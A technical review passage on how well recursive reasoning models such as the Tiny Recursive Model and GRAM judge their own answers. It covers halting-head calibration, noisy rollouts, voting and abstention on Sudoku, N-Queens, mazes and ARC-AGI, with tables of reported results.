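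The Sudoku calibration error needs checking because it is below 0.117, the gap between the average confidence (0.961) and the success rate (0.844) that the paper gives for these rollouts. Calibration error can't be smaller than that gap, so one of the numbers must be wrong or refer to different runs. The high AUROC is easier to believe, since choosing the highest logit found essentially every correct rollout.

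Stronger noise can break this separation. Sghaier and colleagues ran 25 rollouts on each of 1,000 Sudokus at several noise scales. Best-Q@K was 98.5% up to σ = 0.3 but fell to 80.0% at σ = 1.0. Pass@K stayed roughly flat, so the rollouts still included correct grids, but the head gave higher logits to wrong ones. The most frequent grid was still correct on at least 94.5% of the puzzles.

The learned score beats the vote on pencil puzzles at moderate noise but loses to it on Sudokus at high noise, probably because strong noise produces states unlike any in training. Anyone who uses the logit of a noisy rollout as confidence would have to check it at the exact noise scale in use.

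### Taking the highest score

Even a head that is well calibrated on single rollouts becomes overconfident when a procedure keeps only its highest score. Suppose that the head accepts a wrong grid with probability f, and that K rollouts of a puzzle are all wrong. If its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-f)^K$$

With f = 0.1%, the chance that the head accepts at least one wrong grid is 0.1% for one rollout and 9.5% for 100. To keep that chance below 1% over 100 rollouts, the head could accept only about one wrong grid in 10,000.

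Rollouts of the same puzzle are not independent. If many of them end in the same basin, the head will tend to accept all of them or none, so on most puzzles extra rollouts add less risk than the formula predicts. But when a puzzle has many different wrong endings, the head has many chances to accept one by mistake.

The counts in Illouz show this happening. On the pencil puzzles, the head rejected 84 wrong grids after the standard pass, and Gated Answer Resampling then made about 1,870 retries. This count and those below are averages over three random seeds. Retries solved 51.7 of the 84 puzzles. Another 17.3 were still rejected before the last retry, so the head accepted a wrong grid on at least the remaining 15. It therefore accepted less than 1% of the wrong retries, but did so on nearly half of the 32.3 puzzles that the retries failed to solve.

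Selection can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Illouz used Probabilistic TRM to select from the standard pass's grid and the grids from 100 noisy rollouts of 48 steps. On the pencil puzzles, this replaced an average of 2.7 of the standard pass's 212 right grids with wrong grids that had higher logits. This did not happen on Sudoku.

The same effect limits how much computation one can save. Sghaier and colleagues tried ending the search as soon as any rollout had a confidence above 0.9. When they ran the rollouts one after another, the search averaged 76 supervision steps per puzzle instead of 1,600, and accuracy on the pencil puzzles was 94.9%, about the same as with all 100 rollouts. Running them in groups of 16 gave 94.2%, and groups of 50 gave 92.3%. A larger group is more likely to include a rollout that becomes confident early but is wrong, which ends the search before a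 right one appears.

A stricter threshold reduces the accuracy lost by stopping early. Corbett and colleagues checked 16 rollouts after every third answer-state update and stopped at the first one above a threshold. On their 42 held-out pencil puzzles, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 increased accuracy from 68.6% to 75.2%, close to the 75.7% from complete runs, while using 35% of the computation. On Sudoku-Extreme, a threshold of 0.95 matched the accuracy of complete runs with 14.5% of the computation.

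A user who wants a probability for the final answer would need to calibrate the whole procedure rather than a single rollout. This means fixing the noise scale, the number of rollouts and the stopping rule, running the procedure on labelled puzzles, and recording how often the final answer is right at each value of the winning logit. The conformal cutoff described earlier would also work on the winning logit. Neither correction has been published for noisy recursive models, and both would have to be repeated after any change to K or σ.

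### Abstaining when the retries run out

Gated Answer Resampling was built to answer every puzzle. If the head rejects every attempt, the method returns the grid with the highest logit, though a cautious user could withhold that grid instead. Before the 64th retry, the head had still accepted nothing on 2.9% of the 140 retried Sudokus and 20.6% of the 84 retried pencil puzzles, or 0.4% of the full Sudoku test set and 5.6% of the full pencil puzzle test set.

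We can use Illouz's counts to work out limits on how well such a system would do. The last row of the table gives the score when each wrong answer loses 4 points, as before.

| | Sudoku, standard pass only | Sudoku, up to 64 retries | Pencil puzzles, standard pass only | Pencil puzzles, up to 64 retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers released | 859 | at most 994.3 | 212 | at most 263.7 |
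| Wrong answers released | 1 | at least 1.7 | 12 | at least 27 |
| Coverage | 86.0% | about 99.6% | 72.7% | about 94.4% |
| Selective accuracy | 99.9% | at most 99.8% | 94.6% | at most 90.7% |
| Score | 855 | at most 988 | 164 | at most 156 |

Retrying is clearly worthwhile on Sudoku. Even under the least favourable reading of the counts, it would score about 967, compared with 855 for abstaining after one pass.

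On the pencil puzzles, retrying raises ordinary accuracy by almost 17 points but lowers the score of a system that can abstain when each mistake cancels four right answers. With retries, the system gives about 67 more answers, of which at most 52 (78%) are right, just short of the 80% needed to break even. Retries raise the score on these puzzles only if a mistake cancels fewer than about 3.4 right answers. If mistakes count for more than that, the system should abstain after the standard pass or require a higher logit from a retry than from the first attempt.

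The benefit of retrying also depends on the puzzle type. Retries solved 42 of the 55 rejected Sudokus in the pencil-puzzle set, but only 2.3 of the 16 rejected Heyawake and Nurikabe grids. On types like these, the model almost never finds the solution, so more attempts mostly produce more wrong grids that the head might accept.

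## Experiments that build uncertainty into training

When someone adds noise to a finished model, they choose its scale for accuracy, so the spread of the answers need not match how uncertain the model ought to be. Training could make it match if the noise is present while the model learns, because the loss can then adjust the noise's size for each puzzle. Randomness in training doesn't guarantee this, however. Dillon's winner-take-all training varies the starting states but rewards only the best run, so it doesn't reward a realistic spread. Training can also teach a model to score its own answers, as it does with the halting head. Researchers have tried several versions of both ideas, mostly to raise accuracy or save computation, so working out what their results imply about confidence takes some arithmetic.

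### How GRAM learns its noise

GRAM, a model with 10 million parameters that Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026) presented in *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, has the same two states, deep supervision and halting head as the Tiny Recursive Model. It differs in how it updates the answer state y. The network first computes a proposal u and then adds a random vector to it:

$$u = f(y + z), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\mu(u),\, \sigma^2(u)\bigr), \qquad y \leftarrow u + \varepsilon$$

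A small extra network uses the proposal to compute the mean μ and spread σ of the noise separately for each position in the grid. The noise can therefore vary in size across the grid, and its mean can push the answer in a particular direction. The model draws new noise at each of the 48 updates of the answer state, while the updates of the reasoning state z stay deterministic.

Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the right grid a, averaged over every random path τ that the model could take on puzzle x:

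$$p(a \mid x) = \int p(a \mid \tau, x)\, p(\tau \mid x)\, d\tau$$

There are far too many paths to compute this. Baek and colleagues use a standard substitute, variational inference, which needs a second noise network. The second network also sees the right grid, and it supplies the noise during training. Call its distribution q and that of the first network p. At test time nobody can supply the right grid, so the model draws its noise from p. The loss at each supervision step, averaged over noise drawn from q, is

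$$L = -\log p(a \mid y) \;+\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\varepsilon \mid u, a)\,\|\,p(\varepsilon \mid u)\bigr) \;+\; L_{\text{halt}}$$

The first term is the usual error on the cells of the decoded grid. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from p. It limits how much of the answer the informed network can leak into the recursion and trains the uninformed network to imitate the informed one. The divergence's weight β is 0.1 for Sudoku and between 0.04 and 0.5 for the other puzzles. The third term is the usual halting loss. To save memory, the code computes the divergence only for the last of the three rounds in each step. Baek and colleagues checked on two tasks that the complete objective still improves throughout training.

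The second term is where the model learns how much to vary. For a single number in the state, it equals

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma_q} + \frac{\sigma_q^2 + (\mu_q - \mu_p)^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Suppose a puzzle has two equally common answers, and the informed network shifts this number by +1 for one of them and by −1 for the other, with a spread of 0.1. The uninformed network can't predict which answer is wanted, so its average divergence is smallest with a mean of 0 and a spread of about 1 (a variance of 0.1² + 1² = 1.01). If the puzzle had only one answer and the network could predict the shift, the best spread would be 0.1. The loss therefore favours wider noise when the puzzle leaves the answer open than when it determines the answer.

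GRAM answers a puzzle by running several times with noise from p, decoding each final answer state, and returning the most frequent grid. Baek and colleagues turn off the halting head at test time so that every run takes the same number of steps.

### GRAM's accuracy

With one sample per puzzle, GRAM solved 86.6% of Sudoku-Extreme, compared with 83.6% for a Tiny Recursive Model that Baek and colleagues trained themselves. Both figures are averages over three training runs, and the gap is only about twice its standard error. GRAM scored 50.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and 9.5% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with the 44.6% and 7.8% that Jolicoeur-Martineau published for the Tiny Recursive Model. Because a single sample can't benefit from a vote, Baek and colleagues credit the improvement to training, in which noise exposes the network to more varied states. This argument is stronger for Sudoku than for ARC-AGI,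 where GRAM draws one sample for each of a thousand transformed versions of the puzzle and the usual vote then picks the answer.

Sampling and disguising have much the same effect. GRAM's accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 rises steadily with the number of samples when the puzzles are not disguised, but extra samples add nothing with 50 disguised versions of each puzzle. Measuring disagreement on ARC-AGI may therefore not require a new model, because the votes that the standard evaluation discards already show it.

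With 20 samples, GRAM's Sudoku accuracy rises to 96.1%. A Tiny Recursive Model that uses the same computation for a single run of 320 steps gets 92.1%. But Corbett and colleagues got 96.8% from a vote over 16 noisy runs of an ordinary trained model, which was slightly stronger to begin with. GRAM's accuracy also barely drops, to 96.0%, if its noise has a learned spread but no learned mean. So for puzzles with one solution, there is little sign that learning the noise gives more accurate answers than adding it after training.

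The benefit is much larger when a puzzle has several solutions. Baek and colleagues tested two such tasks. In N-Queens, the model gets a chessboard with a few queens on it and must add the rest so that no two attack each other. The 8×8 boards have 1.65 stored solutions on average, and the 10×10 boards have 2.93. In graph colouring, the model must give each point of a network one of three colours so that no two connected points match. The table also includes an autoregressive transformer, which samples its answer piece by piece.

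| | Tiny Recursive Model | Autoregressive transformer | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid 8×8 boards, one output | 66.8% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Valid 10×10 boards, one output | 17.5% | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| Share of 8×8 solutions found in 20 samples | 22.6% | 84.8% | 89.7% |
| Share of 10×10 solutions found in 20 samples | 2.0% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| Colouring conflicts, 8 points, one output | 109.3 | 37.3 | 8.3 |
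| Colouring conflicts, 10 points, one output | 170.7 | 101.7 | 31.3 |

The Tiny Recursive Model gets worse as the number of solutions grows, because training gives it conflicting targets for the same input and it can output only one grid. GRAM's accuracy on 8×8 boards stays flat. The transformer does nearly as well as GRAM on N-Queens, so most of the improvement there comes from being able to sample. Recursion seems to matter more for the colouring task.

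Without the learned mean, the most frequent of 20 samples is a valid 8×8 board only 62.1% of the time, compared with 100.0% for the full model. With the mean but no randomness, the model scores 0% on both N-Queens and Sudoku. Presumably the network then learns to rely on hints from the informed network, which are missing at test time.

Baek and colleagues also tried adding the noise to the reasoning state instead. Adding it once per round, at the last update before the answer state changes, gave 99.2% on 8×8 boards, about the same as the standard design. Adding it at all four updates of the reasoning state gave 0%. They attribute the failure to overfitting, because the informed network can pass on four times as much information about the target. In Illouz's experiments on already trained models, randomising the answer state worked much better than randomising the reasoning state. That difference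 may disappear when the network is trained with the noise, but the only evidence is from one small task.

### What GRAM's votes are worth

The share of samples that give a particular grid can more reasonably be treated as a probability in GRAM than in a model with noise added later. GRAM's training approximately maximises the probability of sampling the right grid, which favours shares that match the true frequencies.

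The published accuracies nevertheless show that GRAM's vote shares are too low on Sudoku when read as confidences. On average, 86.6% of samples are right, while the most frequent grid among 20 samples is right for 96.1% of puzzles. When the most frequent grid is right, all its votes come from right samples, so these votes make up at most 86.6% of all votes. The most frequent grid is wrong for the other 3.9% of puzzles, where its votes can add at most another 3.9%. Its average vote share is therefore at most 90.5%, at least 5.6 percentage points below its accuracy.

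The same calculation for Corbett and colleagues' noisy runs gives a shortfall of at least 9.3 points. Both numbers are lower limits, so we can't conclude from them that GRAM is closer to the truth. A user with labelled puzzles could correct a shortfall by remapping the shares. Baek and colleagues measured accuracy, conflicts and the number of solutions found. They didn't measure calibration or abstention, though they write that high-stakes use would require uncertainty calibration.

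GRAM's halting head has a problem that the Tiny Recursive Model's does not. During training it reads states that the informed network has steered with knowledge of the answer, and at test time it reads states without that help. Right answers are probably more common in the first case, so the head would learn odds that are too high for the second. Baek and colleagues also describe an optional value head v, which learns to predict from the current state whether the final answer will be right. With r equal to 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, its loss is

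$$L_{\text{value}} = \sum_t \bigl(v(\text{state}_t) - r\bigr)^2$$

This is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, applied during training. This head is the closest thing in the paper to a stated confidence. Baek and colleagues suggest using it to choose among samples, but all their results use the vote.

### Random starting states

According to Inui and colleagues, the model in *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) starts from a random state that doesn't depend on the puzzle and adds noise to its updates. A model that always starts from the same vectors only needs to find the answer from there, but varying the start during training forces it to reach the answer from many states, which should widen the basin around the answer.

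In one of Baek and colleagues' comparisons, adding randomness only at test time worked less well than training with it. When they gave an ordinary Tiny Recursive Model random starting states at test time, its single-run accuracy on Sudoku fell from 83.6% to 79.9%. Voting over 20 starts raised accuracy to 91.2%, still well below GRAM's.

*Equilibrium Reasoners* interprets right answers as favourable attractors and failures as spurious ones, where an attractor is a state or set of states that the recursion is drawn towards. On this view, extra steps and restarts help by bringing a run into the basin of a favourable attractor. For different amounts of computation, the paper plots accuracy against the residual, the size of the change that one more update would make to the hidden state. More computation can lower the average residual and raise accuracy together, even if a single run's residual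 is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. A run caught by a spurious fixed point also has a residual near zero, like the 239 settled Sudoku failures that Shi and colleagues found.

With random starts, one can restart the model on the same puzzle and check whether it reaches the same answer, a test that the residual can't replace. If training has widened the basins around right answers more than those around wrong ones, agreement between restarts would suggest that the answer is correct. To use agreement to decide when the model should abstain, someone would have to count how often restarts agree on a wrong grid.

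### Internal costs

Predictive coding networks already compute a quantity, called the energy, that looks like a measure of doubt. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the energy is the sum of the squared prediction errors. The network adjusts all its activities to reduce this energy. In *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, Salvatori and Forasassi (2026) joined the ends of such a network into a loop so that it works recursively. They trained it on Sudoku with supervision after every stage, much as the Tiny Recursive Model is trained.

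High energy can't indicate a bad answer, because a network that has settled on a wrong grid would have the same energy as one that has settled on the right grid. Salvatori and Forasassi prove that, under certain conditions on the weights, the network has exactly one equilibrium for each input and its energy there is zero. They loosen these conditions in their larger experiments but still aim for a state of zero energy.

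They therefore use another score, which they call the self-cost. For each cell it takes the probability of the digit that the network prefers, and it averages the negative logarithms over the grid:

$$C_{\text{self}} = -\frac{1}{81}\sum_{i=1}^{81} \log \max_k\, p_i(k)$$

A self-cost of 0.01 corresponds to a typical cell probability of 0.99. To use the score, they relabel the digits of a puzzle in 1,024 ways, solve each version separately, and keep the answer with the lowest self-cost. Their smaller model, with 105,000 parameters, solved 85.7% of the boards using one version of each and 99.3% using all 1,024. The boards come from Sudoku-hard, where two simple deduction rules are enough to solve 88.5% of the test puzzles. An oracle that picks a correct answer whenever any version produces one would have done at most 0.2 percentage points better.

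This result is surprisingly good, because single-cell probabilities are an unreliable measure of confidence in the whole grid. But here the score only compares answers to the same puzzle. All 1,024 versions have the same number of blanks, so neither the score's bias towards puzzles with fewer blanks nor differences in difficulty affect the comparison. The probabilities can also be too high, as long as they are higher for right grids than for wrong ones.

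Abstention requires comparisons between puzzles, which Salvatori and Forasassi do not report. They ran this test on 5,000 boards, so the best model failed on about 35, and for at least 25 or so of those, none of the 1,024 answers was right. The selection still returned the wrong grid with the lowest self-cost, which may well be as low as a right answer's. The self-costs for the 35 failed boards would show whether it is, but the paper gives only accuracy.

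### Learning to leave cells blank

Kornhardt, Chemseddine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning*, trained a model that can express uncertainty while it fills in a grid. The model repeatedly rewrites the grid itself rather than a hidden state. For each open cell $i$, it computes probabilities for the digits and a confidence $c_i$. With probability $c_i$, it writes a digit drawn from those probabilities. Otherwise, it leaves the cell blank or erases its digit. The model also trains on grids it has just filled in, including its mistakes.

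The confidence $c_i$ is useful for deciding when to write a digit, but the loss doesn't train it to match the probability of being right. Besides rewarding correct digits, the loss penalises wrong ones with a factor of $1/(1-c_i)$, which grows steeply as $c_i$ approaches 1. Take a cell with two possible digits, where the model gives one a probability of 0.9 and that probability is accurate. If the digit probabilities stay fixed, the expected loss is lowest when $c_i$ is about 0.61. The model learns a lower confidence than the odds justify, which makes sense if it can come back to the cell later.

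A separate output τ predicts the share of open cells that are currently right, and the model stops when τ is close enough to 1. Kornhardt and colleagues train τ on the absolute difference between prediction and truth, so the best prediction is the median share. That median is 100% whether the whole grid is right with a probability of 60% or 99%. An ideal τ could therefore separate grids that are probably right from grids that are probably wrong, like a halting logit of zero, but no threshold on τ could enforce a stricter standard. Training on the squared difference would make the best prediction the average share, which still wouldn't give the probability that the whole grid is right.

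The model solved 95.2% of 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, compared with 68.8% for the best conventional method on the same kind of network. It apparently trained on far more puzzles than the 1,000 used to train the Tiny Recursive Model, so the two are hard to compare. The 95.2% comes from taking a separate vote for each cell across ten runs, so the final grid may be one that no run produced. Neither τ nor any single run's confidences apply to such a grid. Kornhardt and colleagues report accuracy and the number of steps, but do not count the runs that never met the stopping condition, which a user could have treated as refusals.

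### Adding a head to a frozen model

Researchers can also freeze a trained model and train only a new head on its states. *RecurTrace* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this, starting from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The model runs three of its middle layers repeatedly before it answers. The researchers first train added parts that let each pass use the results of earlier ones. They then freeze everything and train a halting head, which uses the average state over the words of the question to compute the probability that the model should continue.

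An oracle supplies the labels. For each training question, the researchers measure the loss $L_t$ on the correct answer after t passes, for every t up to 16. The label after pass t is "continue" if some later pass lowers the loss by more than a small margin δ:

$$\text{continue at } t \quad \text{if} \quad \min_{t' > t} L_{t'} < L_t - \delta$$

This second stage is cheap. For the largest model, it takes 200 training steps and about 5,000 questions.

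On MathQA, a set of math word problems, the version with 1.7 billion parameters answered 56.9% of 2,400 questions correctly, using an average of 2.04 passes. With a fixed number of passes, its best accuracy was 54.7%, at two passes. The model stopped at the minimum of two passes on nearly all questions. The head sent about 65 questions through more passes, which corrected 56 wrong answers and made 3 right answers wrong.

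This works well for saving computation but would be almost worthless as a sign of correctness, because the head learns whether further passes will help. It should output "stop" both for questions the model has solved and for those it will never solve. About 1,034 of the 2,400 answers were wrong, and the model stopped at the first opportunity on all but at most 9 of those, or at least 99%.

Wang, Feng and colleagues compared their labels with those of an earlier method, which mark whether the current answer is wrong. The earlier labels gave lower accuracy (55.7%), which the researchers explain by saying that these labels do not distinguish questions that need more passes from questions that are too hard. For abstention, the earlier labels are preferable, because a model should decline questions that are too hard. RecurTrace's evaluation covers accuracy, loss and the number of passes, but not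 calibration or abstention.

The two-stage recipe could still be useful for confidence if it used different labels. A Tiny Recursive Model that has memorised its training puzzles produces few wrong finished grids, so its halting head has few mistakes to learn from. A researcher could freeze the model, run it on new puzzles, record which answers are right, and train a new head on those results. The training data would then contain mistakes as often as they occur in use. The new head could use only evidence already in the frozen model's states, but the original halting loss has at least trained the network to put some there.

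### When a rule checker is available

As with Sudoku, a short program can check whether an answer to an N-Queens or graph colouring problem follows all the rules, so no learned score can be a better guide to which answers to trust.

A checker adds less when the model's answers are already more accurate. With a penalty of 4 points for each wrong answer, Salvatori and Forasassi's smaller model scores 85.7 − 4 × 14.3 = 28.5 points per hundred boards if every answer from a single version of each puzzle is released. A checker raises this to 85.7. With 1,024 versions and selection by self-cost, releasing every answer scores 96.5. A checker would raise that to 99.5 at most, mainly by withholding wrong answers and partly by finding right ones that were not selected by self-cost.

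Checkers can also help in training. Baek and colleagues took a trained GRAM, froze everything except the network that controls its noise, and continued with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 whenever the current board was valid, whether or not it matched the stored one. On 10×10 boards, this raised the accuracy of a single sample from 89.7% to 99.1%, and the share of solutions found in 20 samples from 57.5% to 61.8%. A researcher could also train the halting head on the checker's results.

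A score can also be built from the rules themselves, as in the Energy-guided Recursive Model. But this requires rules that someone can write down, and then they can usually write a checker too.

Users need a learned confidence for the other tasks, where answers are harder to check. In ARC-AGI, the solver has to find the rule, so there is no given rule to check an answer against. A MathQA answer doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it was sound. Mazes fall in between. A program can easily check that a path is unbroken, but it has to solve the maze to confirm that the path is the shortest, which makes the model unnecessary.

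When a grid fails the check, even a perfect checker can't predict whether another hundred steps or another ten samples would produce a right one. RecurTrace's head learns to predict this, so a score of that kind would be more useful alongside a checker than a second estimate of whether the grid is right.

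## Tests with several right answers, no right answer or unfamiliar puzzles

Rollouts of the same puzzle can give different answers because the model can't reliably solve it, or because the puzzle has more than one right answer. Abstaining makes sense in the first case, but in the second any right answer may be acceptable.

A Sudoku's only solution might have 2 and 7 in the third and fourth cells of the top row, and 7 and 2 in the cells just below them. Swapping the 2s and 7s in these four cells leaves the same digits in every row, column and block, so the puzzle has to give at least one of the four cells as a clue. Suppose it gives exactly one, and that removing this clue leaves two grids that fit. Writing a wrong digit into an empty cell of the original puzzle instead leaves no grid that fits, because any such grid would be a second solution to the original puzzle.

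A well-behaved model that can give several sampled answers should report the following:

| Puzzle | Grids that fit | Sampled grids | Probability that each sampled grid is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given, and the model can solve it | 1 | all the same | near 1 |
| As given, but the model can't decide between two grids | 1 | split evenly | 0.5 |
| One clue removed | 2 | split evenly | near 1 |
| One false digit added | 0 | any | near 0 |

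The votes are split evenly both when the model can't decide and when the puzzle has two solutions, so vote shares can't tell these situations apart. A separate probability for each grid can. If $p_j$ is the true probability that the j-th different grid is right, then

$$\sum_j p_j = \text{expected number of right answers among the sampled grids}$$

If a puzzle has only one solution, the probabilities that different grids are correct can't add up to more than 1. If the head gives 0.99 to each of two different grids for an ordinary Sudoku, it must be overconfident, and a user can see this without knowing the solution.

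The halting head can't give such probabilities if it was trained on ambiguous puzzles with one stored answer each. It would then give each of two valid grids a probability of 0.5, which looks like uncertainty even though both grids are correct. Training only on puzzles with one solution would avoid this.

### Boards with many solutions

Sghaier and colleagues did this with the queen-placement task N-Queens. Every training board had exactly one solution, but most test boards had several. The researchers ran 20 noisy rollouts per board. On 10×10 boards, the rollout with the highest halting logit was valid 94.9% of the time and the most frequent board 80.9%. The difference was larger on 16×16 boards, and it depended on how many queens the puzzle gave:

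| Queens given (16×16) | Test boards | Median number of solutions | Most frequent board valid | Highest-scored board valid | Any rollout valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 266 | 718 | 0.0% | 13.5% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 322 | 81 | 3.7% | 66.8% | 79.2% |
| 6 | 396 | 12 | 11.6% | 73.2% | 85.1% |
| 7 | 436 | 3 | 33.7% | 77.5% | 85.8% |
| 8 | 406 | 1 | 61.8% | 87.4% | 92.6% |
| 9 | 291 | 1 | 86.3% | 94.8% | 97.9% |
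| 10 | 174 | 1 | 94.3% | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| 11 or more | 209 | 1 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| All | 2,500 | 3 | 43.1% | 75.5% | 82.1% |

Voting fails because valid rollouts end in different solutions, while invalid ones often end in the same board. A rollout usually starts by returning the puzzle with no queen added and reaches a solution later, so all the rollouts that never reach one return the same unfilled board. If eight of 20 rollouts find eight different solutions and three return the unfilled board, the unfilled board wins with three votes. The halting head scores the unfilled board near zero, so it rarely has the highest score.

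This suggests that the head has learned something about what makes a board valid, rather than which board belongs to which puzzle. The 10×10 result is weak evidence for this, because the head might be recognising solutions it saw in training. Only 724 complete solutions exist at that size, and 99.5% of the test boards' completions had also been training targets. The 16×16 boards have over 14 million solutions, and Sghaier and colleagues kept the test solutions out of training, so memory can't explain the result there.

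The head's selections got worse as boards became less like the training boards. When at least one rollout was valid, the head picked a valid one for 99.5% of the boards with 11 or more queens, but for only 84% of those with five. Boards with fewer queens have more solutions, but they also have more to fill in and fewer valid rollouts to find, so the cause isn't clear.

Having several solutions also slows the model down. Among rollouts that reached a valid board, the median first did so at step 3 when the puzzle had one solution, and at step 8 when the researchers had removed four queens, which left a median of 118 solutions. A slow answer can therefore mean that the puzzle had many solutions, and an abstention rule based on speed would withhold some of these valid answers.

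Training on single-solution boards may also help accuracy. Baek and colleagues trained a Tiny Recursive Model on boards with several stored solutions, and it gave a valid 10×10 board only 17.5% of the time, compared with 82.4% for Sghaier and colleagues' model in a standard pass. The comparison is rough because the two sets of boards differ.

### Choosing among maze paths

Maze-Hard is the main evidence against relying on the halting head. Its test set has 1,000 mazes on 30×30 grids, and the model has to mark a shortest path from start to goal. Some mazes have several, such as one in *Energy-Based Reasoners* with two different paths of 111 steps, but the data set stores only one. Sghaier and colleagues ran 100 noisy rollouts per maze and scored them in two ways:

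| What counts as right | Standard pass | Most frequent answer | Highest logit | Any rollout right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the stored path | 83.8% | 87.0% | 84.5% | 95.7% |
| Any shortest path | 90.8% | 93.2% | 91.3% | 98.0% |

When only the stored path counts as correct, the head scores 11.2 percentage points below a perfect selector. Accepting any shortest path reduces the gap to 6.7 points, so about 40% of the original gap came from marking other shortest paths wrong. The remaining gap is about 67 mazes where a correct path was available but the head gave a wrong one a higher logit. Choosing by logit barely beat the standard pass, and it did worse than voting on this test.

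Training on a single stored path may contribute to this but can't fully explain it. The shortfall is largest when only the stored path counts as correct, which is where a head that had learned to recognise that path would do well.

Another possible reason is that, unlike a mistake in a Sudoku, a small detour doesn't show up in any one part of the grid. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports this kind of failure in a different puzzle solver, which has an output for detecting conflicts. Over six runs of 1,000 mazes, the solver gave 33 wrong answers. Of these, 31 were paths that reached the goal but were too long, 22 of them by two steps. The conflict output did not flag these answers.

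Small models can learn to flag mistakes that are visible locally. *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) trained small transformers on routes through four 10×10 mazes. Half of the training routes ended with a step through a wall, followed by an abort signal. This training reduced the share of single attempts that crossed a wall from 22.5% to 9.4%, and aborts replaced some of the failures. Trying again after each abort raised the share of valid routes by 9.3 percentage points. These routes had to reach the target but did not have to be the shortest.

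Shi and colleagues ran a broader comparison, testing several recursive methods both with a rule checker that picks out any right answer and with each method's own way of choosing an answer. The table includes Attractor Models, which solve directly for a state that the recursion would leave unchanged, and the researchers' own method, Input-Conditioned Search.

| Method | Sudoku, checker | Sudoku, own choice | Maze, checker | Maze, own choice |
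|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model, 6,400 steps | 98.2% | 98.1% | 91.6% | 85.1% |
| Probabilistic TRM | 98.3% | 98.3% | 92.4% | 91.8% |
| GRAM, learned score | 97.5% | 97.2% | 90.8% | 84.7% |
| Equilibrium Reasoners | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% | 87.4% |
| Attractor Models | 94.8% | 94.8% | 80.7% | 53.6% |
| Input-Conditioned Search | 99.94% | 99.70% | 100.0% | 99.1% |

On Sudoku, none of the methods loses more than 0.3 points by choosing for itself. On mazes, four of the six lose at least six points, so the difficulty isn't peculiar to one model or one kind of noise. (Probabilistic TRM loses little here, but mainly because its rollouts found a right path for only 92.4% of the mazes, compared with 98.0% in the original study. The reason for that difference is unclear.)

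Input-Conditioned Search supports a more favourable view of the halting head. Its method first runs the model on the original puzzle and returns the answer if the halting logit is above zero. Otherwise, it writes a tentative symbol into an open cell, restarts the model on the modified puzzle, and checks the logit again. It tries up to 24 modifications, then rotated and mirrored versions of the maze.

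We can work out the minimum share of wrong paths the head rejected from the maze results. The ordinary model, run for 6,400 steps, never produced a right path for 8.4% of the mazes, while the search got only 0.9% wrong. The search never revisits an answer it has released, so the head must have rejected the model's original answer in at least 89% of those failures (7.5 of the 8.4 percentage points). Shi and colleagues don't report how many right paths the head also rejected. If it rejected almost none, abstaining at a threshold of zero would give a selective accuracy of about 99%.

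The halting head therefore seems much better at rejecting a wrong path after a short ordinary run than at choosing the best of 100 noisy ones. Part of the reason is that choosing the highest of many scores gives each wrong path a chance to be picked. Sghaier and colleagues also used very strong noise for mazes (σ = 1.0), which had badly damaged the head's choices on Sudoku too. The maze results are less discouraging for abstention after a standard pass than the 6.7-point shortfall suggests.

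Researchers can avoid ambiguous labels with Maze-Unique, a collection of mazes with exactly one path between start and goal. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* describes these mazes as trees, with branches but no loops. Shi and colleagues trained three Tiny Recursive Models on them, and the models solved between 99.8% and 100.0% of the test mazes. Unambiguous labels may not be the only reason for this accuracy, because the mazes are also easier. The model never has to compare the lengths of two routes, so any unbroken path without detours is right. The models also made almost no mistakes on which to test the halting head.

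### Unknown rules in ARC-AGI-2

On ARC-AGI-2, Sghaier and colleagues ran 25 rollouts for each transformed version of a task, kept the rollout with the highest logit, and then took a vote across the versions. The share of tasks whose correct grid ranked first rose from 7.36% to 8.47%, little more than one additional task out of 120. Accuracy with two attempts stayed at 9.72%.

The right grid was among the 100 highest-ranked answers for 15.97% of the tasks, so for about 6% of the tasks, the system produced the right answer but ranked it too low to submit. Because this ranking reflects the vote as well as the head, Sghaier and colleagues also compared rollouts within single versions. They again found a wider gap between pass@K and best-Q@K than on Sudoku.

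They suspect that the head recognises right answers less reliably when a problem is hard to verify. This is plausible for ARC-AGI-2, because checking an answer requires the hidden rule. If the network has inferred the wrong rule, the head may rate a grid that follows it as correct. The N-Queens results also fit this explanation, since those boards have many solutions but are easy to check.

Another possible explanation is that the head never learned what a right answer to a difficult task looks like, even if such answers are recognisable in principle. The model solves very few new ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and each of its training tasks has its own learned vector. Retraining the head on tasks that the model had not memorised could distinguish between the two explanations.

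### Unfamiliar puzzles

*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* tested recursive models on problems that differ from their training data in controlled ways. In its arithmetic task, the model sees a row of numbers and a final value, and has to fill in the hidden operators (plus, minus, times or divided by). The training values run from 0 to 101. The test problems use new combinations of numbers, and half of the test is harder still because the final values run from 102 to 201. Accuracy dropped sharply on these larger values:

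| Model | Values from 0 to 101 | Values from 102 to 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 92.0% | 13.8% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 98.8% | 36.2% |
| The paper's own model | 96.3% | 71.2% |
| The same model, with errors propagated back along a different part of the recursion | 99.6% | 8.8% |

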